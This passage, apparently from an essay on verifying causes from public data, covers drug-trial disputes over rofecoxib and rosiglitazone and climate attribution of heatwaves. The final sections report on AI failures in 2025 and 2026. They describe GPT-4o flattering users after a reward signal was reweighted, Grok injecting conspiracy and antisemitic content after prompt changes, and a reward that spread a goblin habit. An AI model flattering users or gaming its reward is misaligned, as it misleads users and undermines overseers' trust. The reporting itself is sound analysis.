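But their main result had a weakness. The relative risk ranged from 1.04 to 2.93 depending on what the trial had compared rofecoxib with, according to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*. It was lowest against placebo and highest against naproxen, as one would expect if Merck were right. The difference could easily have been chance, because the placebo trials had so few heart attacks, but those trials still gave little independent support to the claim that rofecoxib was to blame.

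A later analysis compared rofecoxib with placebo instead of naproxen. Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled published and unpublished data from 30 Merck trials with 20,152 participants, as HCPLive reports. They counted clotting events and deaths from any cause. By December 2000, when 21 of the trials were complete, patients on rofecoxib had these events at 2.18 times the rate of those on placebo, according to HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000*. The excess was 35% in the data to June 2001, 39% by April 2002 and 43% by September 2004. The December 2000 estimate was too imprecise to exclude chance, so asking for more data would have been reasonable then, but it was much harder to defend by 2002. Some of the trials were unpublished at the time, so Merck could have done this analysis years before outsiders could.

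Independent data did exist, in health records of the kind that Sentinel now searches. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues (2005) used records from Kaiser Permanente in California, which insures and treats its members. Mayor's *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* describes the cohort as members aged 18 to 84 treated with a painkiller of this family between 1999 and 2001. Just under a million had taken ibuprofen, about 435,000 naproxen, 40,000 celecoxib (a rival COX-2 drug from Pfizer) and 27,000 rofecoxib.

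Graham's team compared members who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar members who did not, and checked which drugs each had been taking. The odds of these events were 1.59 times as high on rofecoxib as on celecoxib (1.10 to 2.32), and 3.58 times as high at rofecoxib doses above 25 mg (1.27 to 10.11). For rare events, an odds ratio is close to a relative risk. Naproxen showed no protection, with an odds ratio of 1.14 (1.00 to 1.30) against people who had stopped taking such drugs.

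Celecoxib was a sensible comparison because doctors gave both drugs to patients with sensitive stomachs. If celecoxib also harms the heart, as a trial that Bresalier and colleagues mention suggests, the comparison understates the risk from rofecoxib. As in Sentinel's comparisons, differences between patients that the records largely miss could also have distorted the result, in this case differences in smoking and use of over-the-counter aspirin. The study's best-known figure, 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, also depends on assumptions about how the risk applied to the whole country. It is an estimate of scale and can't be used to identify which patients would have stayed well without the drug.

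### Rosiglitazone and the results GSK had to post

The evidence against rosiglitazone (Avandia), a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), became public through a dispute over an antidepressant, paroxetine. In 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK, accusing it of hiding unfavourable trials of paroxetine in children. GSK settled and agreed to post summaries of its drug trials on a public website. These included trials of rosiglitazone that no journal had published.

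Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic used the website for a 2007 meta-analysis. They combined 42 trials covering 27,847 patients, according to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone as in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 1.64 times as high (0.98 to 2.74), just short of statistical significance.

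GSK had already pooled its own trials, and in 2006 it gave the FDA an analysis of individual patients' records that showed a 31% increase in a broader group of heart problems. Most doctors learned of the possible risk only when Nissen and Wolski published in 2007. That July an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, but it also voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market.

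Nissen and Wolski had only summaries, so they could not see when an event had occurred or check whether a recorded heart attack was real. None of the trials had been designed to measure heart risk, and heart attacks were rare, with 86 on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups.

The choice of statistical method matters when events are rare. Suppose one patient in 100 on the drug has a heart attack and none in 100 on placebo. The odds ratio is infinite, so many analysts add half an event to every cell of the table, which makes it about 3. If neither group has any heart attacks, the analyst can drop the trial, or add the halves and get an odds ratio of 1, which pulls the combined result towards no effect. Nissen and Wolski's method gave no weight to such trials. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, tested whether other reasonable choices would change the conclusion.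 *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant with different corrections, though the re-analyses still tended towards an increase.

A larger set of 54 trials, which went before the FDA in 2010, had the same problem. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* counts 15 trials with no major heart event or cardiovascular death in any group and 21 more with events in only one group. In 66% of the trials, more patients dropped out of the comparison group than the rosiglitazone group. If researchers stopped counting events once patients left, those on rosiglitazone had more time to have a recorded heart attack, which would make the drug look more dangerous than it was.

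### RECORD and the second look at its files

GSK was already running RECORD, a trial designed to measure the heart risk. European regulators had asked for it in 2000. In 4,447 patients, it compared rosiglitazone plus one of two standard diabetes drugs with the two standard drugs together. In the results, published in 2009, patients on rosiglitazone were no more likely to die or go to hospital for cardiovascular reasons, with a hazard ratio (a relative risk that takes account of timing) of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), but they had about twice the risk of heart failure.

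For heart attacks alone the ratio was 1.14, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.63. The interval includes both 1 and Nissen and Wolski's 1.43, so RECORD did not refute their estimate, although its supporters sometimes wrote as if it had. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could have affected who went to hospital and which events were passed on for review.

In 2010 European regulators took rosiglitazone off the market and the FDA severely restricted its use. FDA reviewers had questioned how the RECORD trial had classified some of its cases, and the agency asked for an independent review. Experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined the trial's data and judged the events again. They confirmed the original results, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. In November 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions, concluding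 that the data did not show a higher risk of heart attack than with the standard diabetes drugs.

In the re-adjudication, Duke's experts reassessed whether patients had had heart attacks, which they could not have done from the posted summaries alone. A cardiologist needs the hospital notes, the heart tracing and the blood tests to decide whether a patient with chest pain had a heart attack, and GSK's trial files were the place to look for them. But the experts could only rejudge what the trial had collected. They couldn't undo the effects of everyone knowing who took which drug, and the number of heart attacks remained small.

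GSK later opened patient-level data from other trials to outside researchers. Using such data from 33 trials, Joshua Wallach and colleagues (2020) calculated an odds ratio for heart attacks of 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), which is lower than Nissen and Wolski's 1.43, though the interval includes that figure. For heart failure, the odds ratio was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09). In 26 of the 29 trials that earlier meta-analyses had also included, the patient records contained more heart attacks than GSK's summaries. Nissen and Wolski probably overstated the heart-attack risk, and they had too little data to estimate it precisely. But the summaries they relied on were incomplete, and this was discovered only when outsiders could read the underlying records.

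### Money and conclusions

The rosiglitazone dispute also let researchers measure whether authors' opinions were associated with their financial ties. Wang and colleagues (2010), in the BMJ, examined 202 articles that discussed rosiglitazone and heart attacks. In 45% of them, at least one author had a financial conflict of interest. Authors who played down the risk were 3.38 times as likely (2.26 to 5.06) to have ties to makers of diabetes drugs as those who thought the drug raised the risk.

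Trials of rosiglitazone and its rival pioglitazone also reported more favourable results and conclusions when the corresponding author had financial ties to the sponsor, and less favourable ones when a competitor had paid for the trial, according to *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*. So an outsider may not be disinterested. Nissen had disclosed research funding, through his clinic, from several drug companies, including Takeda, the maker of pioglitazone.

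The broadest evidence is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The review included only four papers on harms, the question that mattered with both rofecoxib and rosiglitazone. The ratio for harms was 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93), and the reviewers rated this evidence as very low in quality.

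A newer project is building a larger database of trials and their funding. Its preliminary result, in an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, suggests that commercially funded trials show effects about 10% more favourable, measured in odds ratios (a ratio of 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96). About a third of the trials had no reported funding source.

These are correlations, and money may not be the cause. A company may hire experts who already like its drug, and it may pay for large trials only when earlier results are promising. It may also choose a comparison that makes its product look better, and *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* cites evidence that researchers with conflicts do this more often. Poor technique is not an obvious explanation. Cochrane found that sponsored studies were more likely than others to properly conceal from patients and doctors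 who was taking what, and found no clear difference in the other standard safeguards. VIGOR was also well run by these standards, and the dispute was over which events the paper included and its explanation of what caused them.

A correlation also cannot show who was right in a particular dispute. Merck had an obvious interest in the naproxen explanation, and plaintiffs' lawyers had an obvious interest in rejecting it, but it was the placebo data that undermined it. Some authors in Wang's study who had ties to drug companies and doubted the heart-attack risk were closer to the FDA's 2013 position than those who had accepted that the risk was real.

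## Attributing heatwaves and floods from public climate data

A comparison with patients on a placebo largely settled the rofecoxib dispute. Climate scientists cannot observe an Earth without greenhouse gas emissions, so they estimate what its weather would have been from old weather records and climate models, which are computer programs that use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere and oceans behave. Most of the records and model results are public, so people outside a study can often redo it.

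The best-known group in this field is World Weather Attribution (WWA), which Geert Jan van Oldenborgh and Friederike Otto founded in 2014. According to WWA's *FAQs*, its core researchers come from Imperial College London, the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute, the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre and other institutions. The group publishes its findings within days or weeks of a disaster, while people are still arguing about what caused it.

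### The eight steps

*A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) sets out WWA's method. The team should first choose an event by how much harm it did, regardless of the expected result, and check that the records are long enough and that climate models can represent this kind of weather. One of the protocol's examples is the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016.

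The second step is to turn the event into a number, such as a temperature or an amount of rain, over a stated area and period. In the Louisiana case, researchers used three-day rainfall at weather stations along the central Gulf Coast. They could then ask how likely rain at least that heavy is, now and in a cooler climate. Averaging over a large area smooths out local variation, which makes a warming trend stand out and raises the final figure. If researchers choose the area and duration that make the event look most extreme, it seems rarer. The protocol therefore calls for them to record what they chose and why.

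In the third step, they look for a trend in the observations. They fit a statistical curve that shifts with the global average temperature to past extremes, then use it to estimate the probability of the event in today's climate and in the climate of about 1900. For Louisiana, they had 19 stations with at least 80 years of data. The rain was roughly a once-in-500-years event in the current climate (95% interval 360 to 1,400 years) and 2.8 times as likely as in 1900 (1.7 to 3.8).

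Attribution studies ideally use 150 years of consistent records, but these hardly ever exist. Stations move, instruments change, and people make typing errors. At one station, a misplaced decimal point produced a daily rainfall total of 660 mm, which did not appear in newspapers or satellite data. Researchers usually also leave the disaster itself out of the statistical fit. They studied the place because of the disaster, so including it would exaggerate the trend.

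To explain why heavy rain has become more common, the team needs climate models as well as rain gauge records, and the fourth step is to check which models are good enough. A model that divides the world into squares 200 km across can't produce a realistic hurricane. Others get the seasons wrong, or produce extremes that vary much more or less than real ones. If fewer than two models pass, Philip and colleagues do not accept the result as a robust attribution. For heatwaves in India, they describe models that showed strong warming of the hottest afternoon of the year where observations showed none. The researchers rejected these models because they left out irrigation and probably understated the cooling effect of air pollution.

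The fifth step is the comparison. Researchers can run a model many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times with pre-industrial levels, then count how often the event occurs in each set. Alternatively, they can simulate the whole period since the 19th century and compare early years with recent ones. After Storm Desmond flooded northern England and Scotland in 2015, a very large set of simulations of the first kind suggested that rain now expected once in 5 years would have occurred about once in 10 years (6 to 18) without human influence on the climate.

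In the sixth step, the team combines the observations and models into one estimate. If the models differ by more than chance would explain, the team widens the uncertainty. If the models and observations show incompatible trends, it makes no attribution.

The seventh step is to examine why the weather did so much damage. For a drought in São Paulo, researchers found no trend in rainfall over the area that feeds the city's reservoirs, but many more people were using the water, and each of them was using more. The last step is to communicate the results, including in a report detailed enough for another scientist to reproduce all of them. Researchers can reach one of four verdicts: climate change made the event more likely, it made the event less likely, it left the event's frequency unchanged, or they cannot tell. They could not tell for a 2017 Mediterranean heatwave because the available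 models exaggerated how much extreme heat varies in the region, even though the observations showed a clear increase.

### Probability ratios and attributable fractions

The probability ratio is PR = *p*₁ / *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the probability, in any one year of today's climate, of an event at least as extreme as the one that happened, and *p*₀ is the same probability in a climate without human emissions. A ratio of 1 means that the emissions did not change how often such events occur.

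The attributable fraction, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ or 1 − 1/PR, is the share of today's probability that would be missing without the emissions. For the Louisiana rain it is 1 − 1/2.8, or about 0.64. Over a very long time, today's climate would bring 100 such downpours for every 36 in the climate of 1900, but nobody can tell whether the 2016 downpour was one of the extra 64.

The formula only makes sense when the ratio is above 1. A 2013 cold wave in Peru had a ratio of 0.08, which would give a fraction of −11.5. The useful figure here is 1 minus the ratio, or 0.92, which is the share of such cold waves that warming has prevented.

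### The Pacific Northwest in June 2021

In late June 2021, Portland, Seattle and Vancouver broke their temperature records by about 3 to 5 °C. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, the highest temperature ever measured in Canada, and a wildfire hit it the next day. Officials estimated 619 heat-related deaths in British Columbia, 196 in Washington State and 100 in Oregon.

*Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) defined the event as the highest afternoon temperature of the year, averaged over a box around the three cities that covered where most of the people lived. That average reached 39.7 °C in 2021, and the previous record was 34.0 °C.

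A jump of that size was hard to fit statistically. When the researchers left 2021 out of the fit, as WWA usually does, the curve had an upper limit of about 35.5 °C. According to that curve, the heatwave that had just happened was impossible even in today's climate. When they left 2021 out but accepted only curves that allowed such a temperature, they estimated that the event would occur less than once in 10,000 years. Including 2021 gave an estimate of about once in 1,000 years, with a 95% interval that ruled out only frequencies higher than once in 100 years. They used the third estimate and admitted that none of the three was fully satisfying.

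Based on observations alone, the probability ratio was 390, but its interval ran from 3.2 to infinity. (The ratio is infinite when the fitted curve gives the event zero probability in the cooler climate.) The researchers then added results from 21 climate models that had passed their tests, and concluded that the heatwave would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. Warming also made it about 2 °C hotter (1.2 to 2.8).

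So if *p*₁ is 1 in 1,000, *p*₀ is at most 1 in 150,000, and the attributable fraction is at least 1 − 1/150, or 0.993. For every 1,000 heatwaves like this in today's climate, the cooler climate would have had fewer than 7. The figure of 1 in 150,000 is much less certain than the fraction. If the heatwave is a once-in-100-years event and the ratio is still 150, *p*₀ becomes 1 in 15,000, while the fraction stays the same. The ratio depends somewhat on how rare the event is, but Philip and colleagues say their general conclusion does not depend strongly on the exact return period.

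They also had to assume that the heatwave was very bad luck, drawn from the same statistical distribution as earlier ones. Dry soil or some other feedback might have amplified the heat in a way that the older data could not show, in which case the method would not apply. They checked roughly whether luck was plausible by counting how many regions of similar size the world's land contains, about 60. If each independently has a once-in-1,000-years heatwave, one should occur somewhere about every 15 years. Luck is therefore plausible, but this check does not rule out a feedback.

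Anyone who disagrees with these choices can redo the analysis with different ones, because the temperature series are on the Climate Explorer, a public website of the Dutch meteorological institute, which the researchers also used for the fitting. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the heatwave using only its US part and the average temperature over five days instead of the hottest afternoon. The median probability ratio was above 10,000, with a lower bound of 7, and even a ratio of 7 gives an attributable fraction of 0.86. Warming was estimated to have added 3.1 °C (1.4 to 5.1). Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so the check was not fully independent.

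These figures don't measure the share of deaths that warming caused. Deaths depend on how well a place has prepared, which can change faster than the climate. According to the protocol, excess deaths from high temperatures more than halved in Paris and Barcelona after the cities introduced heat plans following the 2003 heatwave. In Vancouver, only 39% of households had air conditioning.

### Two answers about Russia in 2010

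July 2010 was by far the warmest July on record in western Russia. The following year, two groups of scientists published seemingly opposite explanations. As Carbon Brief's *New Russian heatwave study solves climate conundrum* recounts, Randy Dole of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues attributed the heatwave mainly to natural atmospheric variability. Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without climate warming.

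In *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (2012), Otto, Massey and colleagues argued that Dole's group and Rahmstorf and Coumou could both be right, because Dole's group had asked about the heatwave's size and Rahmstorf and Coumou about the probability of a record. They ran thousands of simulations, half under 1960s conditions and half under 2000s conditions. Warming had roughly tripled the chance of such a heatwave, according to EarthSky, although natural variability still accounted for most of its size.

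An invented example shows how the two fit together. Suppose a July is 5 °C hotter than people were used to, with warming contributing 1 °C and natural variability the other 4 °C, or 80% of the excess. Without warming, natural variability would have had to produce all 5 °C. If natural swings of 5 °C are a third as common as swings of 4 °C, warming has tripled the probability of such a July, and the attributable fraction is two thirds.

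The estimates still differed after the questions were separated. An 80% probability corresponds to a ratio of 5, while the simulations gave a ratio of 3. One reason may be that Rahmstorf and Coumou measured warming from 1980, while the simulations compared the 2000s with the 1960s.

A 2016 study by Hauser and colleagues added dry soil as a second cause. According to Climate Change Post's summary, very dry soil made a severe heatwave in the region six times as likely, warming made it about three times as likely, and the two together made it 13 times as likely. The attributable fractions are 83% for the soil and 67% for warming. These add up to 150%, but as with the lamp in the causal pie model, the shares need not sum to 100%.

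### Gaps in the records

Under the protocol, researchers cannot do a study without reliable, consistent observations of the event and of similar past events. Where stations are sparse, they can use reanalyses, in which a weather model fills the gaps between measurements, but these represent some extremes, such as tropical downpours, badly. Many poorer countries have few long station records, so the places with the least money to prepare for extreme weather may also be the hardest to study.

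Disaster databases miss some events. Quilcaille and colleagues took their heatwaves from EM-DAT, the most widely used international disaster database, which listed 226 for 2000 to 2023. Only nine were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, although those regions also get dangerous heat. As with unreported drug reactions, an absence of reports is little evidence of how much harm there was.

Choosing which known events to study creates another bias. Philip and colleagues point out that even if researchers choose fairly, they will study less of the weather that warming has made rarer, because there is less of it to study. Attribution studies as a group will therefore lean towards events that have become more common. The bias grows if researchers choose events because they expect a positive result, which, according to the protocol, often seems to happen in the literature. It can also grow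 if they follow the news, which covers some countries more than others. The share of WWA studies that attribute an event to climate change should not be read as the share of extreme weather that climate change has made worse.

Public data also depend on governments, which do most of the collecting. The Pacific Northwest study used airport readings from the US National Weather Service, a global temperature series from NASA, Canadian government records and a reanalysis from the European weather centre. Researchers could replace some of these, because other groups also estimate global temperature and copies of old data survive if an agency takes down its website. But if a government closes a station, nobody can later measure the missing days. The study's long record for the Vancouver area already has a gap from 1980 to 1993 and combines data from three sites.

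### Pielke's criticism and WWA's answers

In *Behind the Curtain*, Roger Pielke, one of WWA's harshest critics, calls its work pseudoscience and a marketing campaign. Part of his case concerns motive. He quotes WWA as wanting to make climate change feel more immediate and so increase support for cutting emissions, and he quotes a statement that scientists first proposed event attribution with the courts in mind. He also objects that WWA shares a funder with a US National Academy study of the field and is represented on the study's committee. Readers should know about such interests, just as they should know who paid for a drug trial, but although these interests are real, they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

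Pielke's technical objections matter more. WWA's fitted curve can only move with global temperature, so any trend in the data will look like an effect of warming. He writes, "That which was to be proven is simply assumed." This is a fair description of the third step, and the protocol itself warns that pollution, irrigation or changes to the land can produce trends too. But researchers avoid this assumption in the model comparison when they run a model with and without human emissions and count the extremes directly. Pielke replies that WWA keeps the model runs that support its result and throws out the others. The protocol's tests mostly concern other things, such as the seasons and the spread of extremes, and in India the researchers threw out models that would have shown an effect of warming.

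Pielke's criticism of the choice of data is more convincing. For the 2024 floods in Nepal, World Weather Attribution (WWA) used one reanalysis twice. The version starting in 1950 showed no trend in extreme rain, while the version starting in 1979 showed a significant increase. Of the two other datasets, one showed an increase and the other a decrease. Pielke concludes that the shortened series decided the outcome. WWA had explained in its report that it included both versions to show how the trend changed with the starting date, and it acknowledged that this distorted the weighting. In a 2023 Mediterranean study, by contrast, WWA decided against using a dataset as its main source because it began only in 1979.

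Either choice is defensible, but a group that chooses afresh each time has the freedom to reach the answer it expects, even in good faith. A fixed rule about which datasets to use would remove most of that freedom. The examples are mainly about rain, where trends are small and noisy, so they cast less doubt on the heatwave results.

Pielke also criticizes World Weather Attribution (WWA) for publishing before peer review. WWA answers that reviewed papers often appear months or years later, when the public has moved on, and that its rapid studies use methods that have already passed review. About a quarter of the studies later appear in journals, and WWA says their main findings have never changed during peer review. But WWA chooses which studies to submit, so those may not be typical of the rest. The rapid studies can contain errors. After a 2024 study of central Europe, WWA corrected the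 increase in intensity in one dataset from 50% to 5%, and said that its overall conclusions still stood.

WWA's answers are general and don't cover the Nepal data. But the dispute does show how much a hostile outsider can check. Pielke found the double-counted dataset by reading WWA's own report, and anyone can recalculate the result without that dataset.

### From heatwaves to named companies

Even if emissions caused most of a heatwave's probability, there is still the question of whose emissions they were. Quilcaille and colleagues tried to answer it for 213 heatwaves and 180 "carbon majors", the large producers of coal, oil, gas and cement. These include companies such as ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco, and whole national industries, such as the former Soviet Union's.

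The emissions estimates come from the Carbon Majors database, which calculates them from companies' production records and standard factors for how much carbon dioxide and methane each product releases. The database goes back to 1854 and covers about 75% of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1850. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute co-wrote the study, which cites his 2014 paper for these data. This step therefore relies on figures on companies' own output, and missing figures leave some emissions out.

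The researchers then ran a simple climate model with all emissions and again with one producer's emissions removed. The difference in warming between the two runs is the warming due to that producer. Together, the 180 producers accounted for 0.67 °C of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023. The researchers then used the same kind of fitted curve as WWA to calculate how much each producer's warming changed the probability of each heatwave.

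That last conversion has no single answer, because the effect of a little extra warming depends on how much warming has already occurred. Removing one company's emissions from today's world gives a different result from adding them alone to the pre-industrial world. The study averages the two results, but a court or another scientist might prefer one of them.

The study found that even the smallest producer, the Russian coal company Elgaugol, made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the pre-industrial climate. A company can have an effect this large relative to the pre-industrial probability and still account for little of today's. Suppose a heatwave had a pre-industrial probability of 1 in 100 million and now has a probability of 1 in 50. A company that added 1 in 10,000 to the probability has multiplied the original by about 10,000, but it has supplied only 0.5%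 of today's. Both numbers are correct, so each side in a lawsuit could cite the one that helps its case. According to Scientific American, many of the study's estimates are also very uncertain because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

The study also attributes to producers the emissions from burning the fuel they sold. Other people burned that fuel in cars and power stations, and physics can't determine how to divide responsibility between them and the producers. Quilcaille and colleagues openly acknowledge this choice and say they hope their results will help fill gaps in the evidence for climate lawsuits.

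### Who can calculate the counterfactual

An oil company that disputes its share can download the temperature records, the disaster list, the climate-model results and the study's code, then change whichever assumption it objects to. It doesn't need the researchers' permission, and neither does a campaigner who thinks the share is too low. They will argue about the assumptions, but both can see how each one changes the result.

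Climate scientists can't rerun the actual weather of June 2021 with less carbon dioxide in the air, but they all share the same physics and can use each other's models to estimate what would have happened without emissions. Investigators of AI failures have no such shared theory for predicting what a particular model would have done under other conditions. They have to rerun the model from its weights, and if the weights are private, they need the developer's cooperation.

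## GPT-4o and Grok in 2025, where the failure was public and the cause private

In late April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, had begun to agree with almost anything they wrote, even when it should have objected. Anyone could see the failure, but only OpenAI could trace its cause, because it keeps the model's weights private. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed publicly twice in the following months, and again only the company could explain why.

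### OpenAI's two accounts of the flattery

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. On the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not explain what it had changed in training. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". Meanwhile, outsiders had found an edit to the system prompt that they thought might be responsible, according to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

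On 2 May OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which attributed the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

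A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, even though the individual scores are the same.

The May post also described how the update got through review. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, though none had explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery. The other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' unease.

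Outsiders could check the flattery, the approximate dates and whether it stopped after the rollback. The rollback resembles dechallenge in drug safety, where a patient stops taking the suspected drug. It is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the rollback reversed everything at once. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change. It reported no such experiment in either post and called its explanation an "early assessment". OpenAI kept the reward weights, test results and testers' comments private. Its admission about the testers is easier to believe because it is embarrassing, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

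### Grok's two failures

Grok answers users' posts on X, the social network that Musk also controls. On 14 May 2025, people who asked it about a baseball player or a picture of a dog received long replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Aric Toler of the New York Times documented the pattern that day, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). X then appears to have systematically deleted the replies, so the public record depended on copies people had saved.

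Two days later xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process (Neowin, 2025). In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI described an instruction to give "a specific response on a political topic", but it did not release the wording or name the person responsible.

This explanation fits what users saw, since a crude instruction could easily make a chatbot bring one topic into unrelated conversations. Some of Grok's replies also said it had orders to treat the genocide as real, but this is weak support because chatbots often invent such details. Outsiders could not establish whether an employee had acted alone or on someone's orders. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not clarify whether the same change was the cause. The company had already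 blamed a former OpenAI employee for an incident in February, when its prompt shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism.

Grok's failure in July was worse. It praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without encouragement. Musk blamed the users, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, had linked Grok's apparent rightward shift to recent changes in its instructions, according to Fortune (2025).

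Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI said it had run ablations, tests that remove parts of the instructions to see which ones matter, and had traced the behavior to three passages. These instructed Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread and to put engaging the user above its values.

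Musk's explanation and xAI's are compatible, because an instruction to match a user's tone gives provocative users more influence. Neither rules out a cause in the trained model. The ablations xAI described changed the instructions but not the model. If another company's model received the same three passages and extremist posts but did not praise Hitler, Grok's training would also have been a necessary cause. No one outside xAI seems to have published a rerun of its tests.

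### What publishing the prompts made checkable

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said the public would be able to review every change. The repository is still on the GitHub page of the company, which is now called SpaceXAI.

Publication helped with a later problem. Users found that Grok 4, a version released in July, often looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. The Decoder (2025) reported that several users, including Willison, reproduced this, although the official instructions did not ask for it. On 15 July xAI explained that Grok had no opinions of its own and could identify xAI as its maker, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". Willison could read the exact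 change on GitHub, and users could repeat the questions to check whether it had worked.

The repository was much less useful for explaining the antisemitic posts. xAI blamed a line about offending politically correct people, but Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this line did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI updated the repository by hand, so the public version could differ from the one in use. An outsider relying on the repository would naturally have suspected a different line, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Decoder reported that xAI removed that line on the evening of 8 July. The revised prompts again encouraged politically incorrect claims backed by evidence, which suggests that xAI did not consider the removed line the main problem.

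Even a complete set of prompts would not have shown how Grok was trained. After the February incident, xAI removed the instructions that protected Musk and Trump, but in tests in April, Grok had not gone back to naming them as major sources of disinformation. The company said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might also be using fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or adjusting the model's outputs in other ways. Neither would be visible in the repository.

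In the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked what checks xAI had introduced after May, whether it had followed its usual process for the July release, and whether tests before either update had shown signs of trouble. Answering the last question would require xAI's internal records.

Outsiders can at least detect that a chatbot has changed, without seeing its prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked models the same questions many times before and after a change. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each period, and measured how similar the two averages were. They repeatedly shuffled the "before" and "after" answers to see how much the averages would differ by chance. If fewer than 5% of shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the real one, they counted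 the real difference as a change.

In an experiment based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the test detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged cases. But the researchers made the changes themselves, so they knew the cause. An outside monitor would not know whether a company had edited the prompt or retrained the model, and would need answers collected before anything went wrong. With a 5% threshold, someone who monitors 100 unchanged topics should expect about five false alarms each time.

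### Tracing goblins through training records

OpenAI later gave a better-documented account of a harmless failure, in which its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

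Conversations in which users had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent as in the rest of ChatGPT. Drug regulators use a similar calculation to find a signal. Here it linked the mentions to the personality but did not explain why other users were also getting goblins.

OpenAI used its training records to look for the cause. Its staff had Codex, the company's coding agent, compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with those words. Staff then found that the words became more common as training went on, by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The habit had apparently spread beyond the setting in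 which OpenAI rewarded it.

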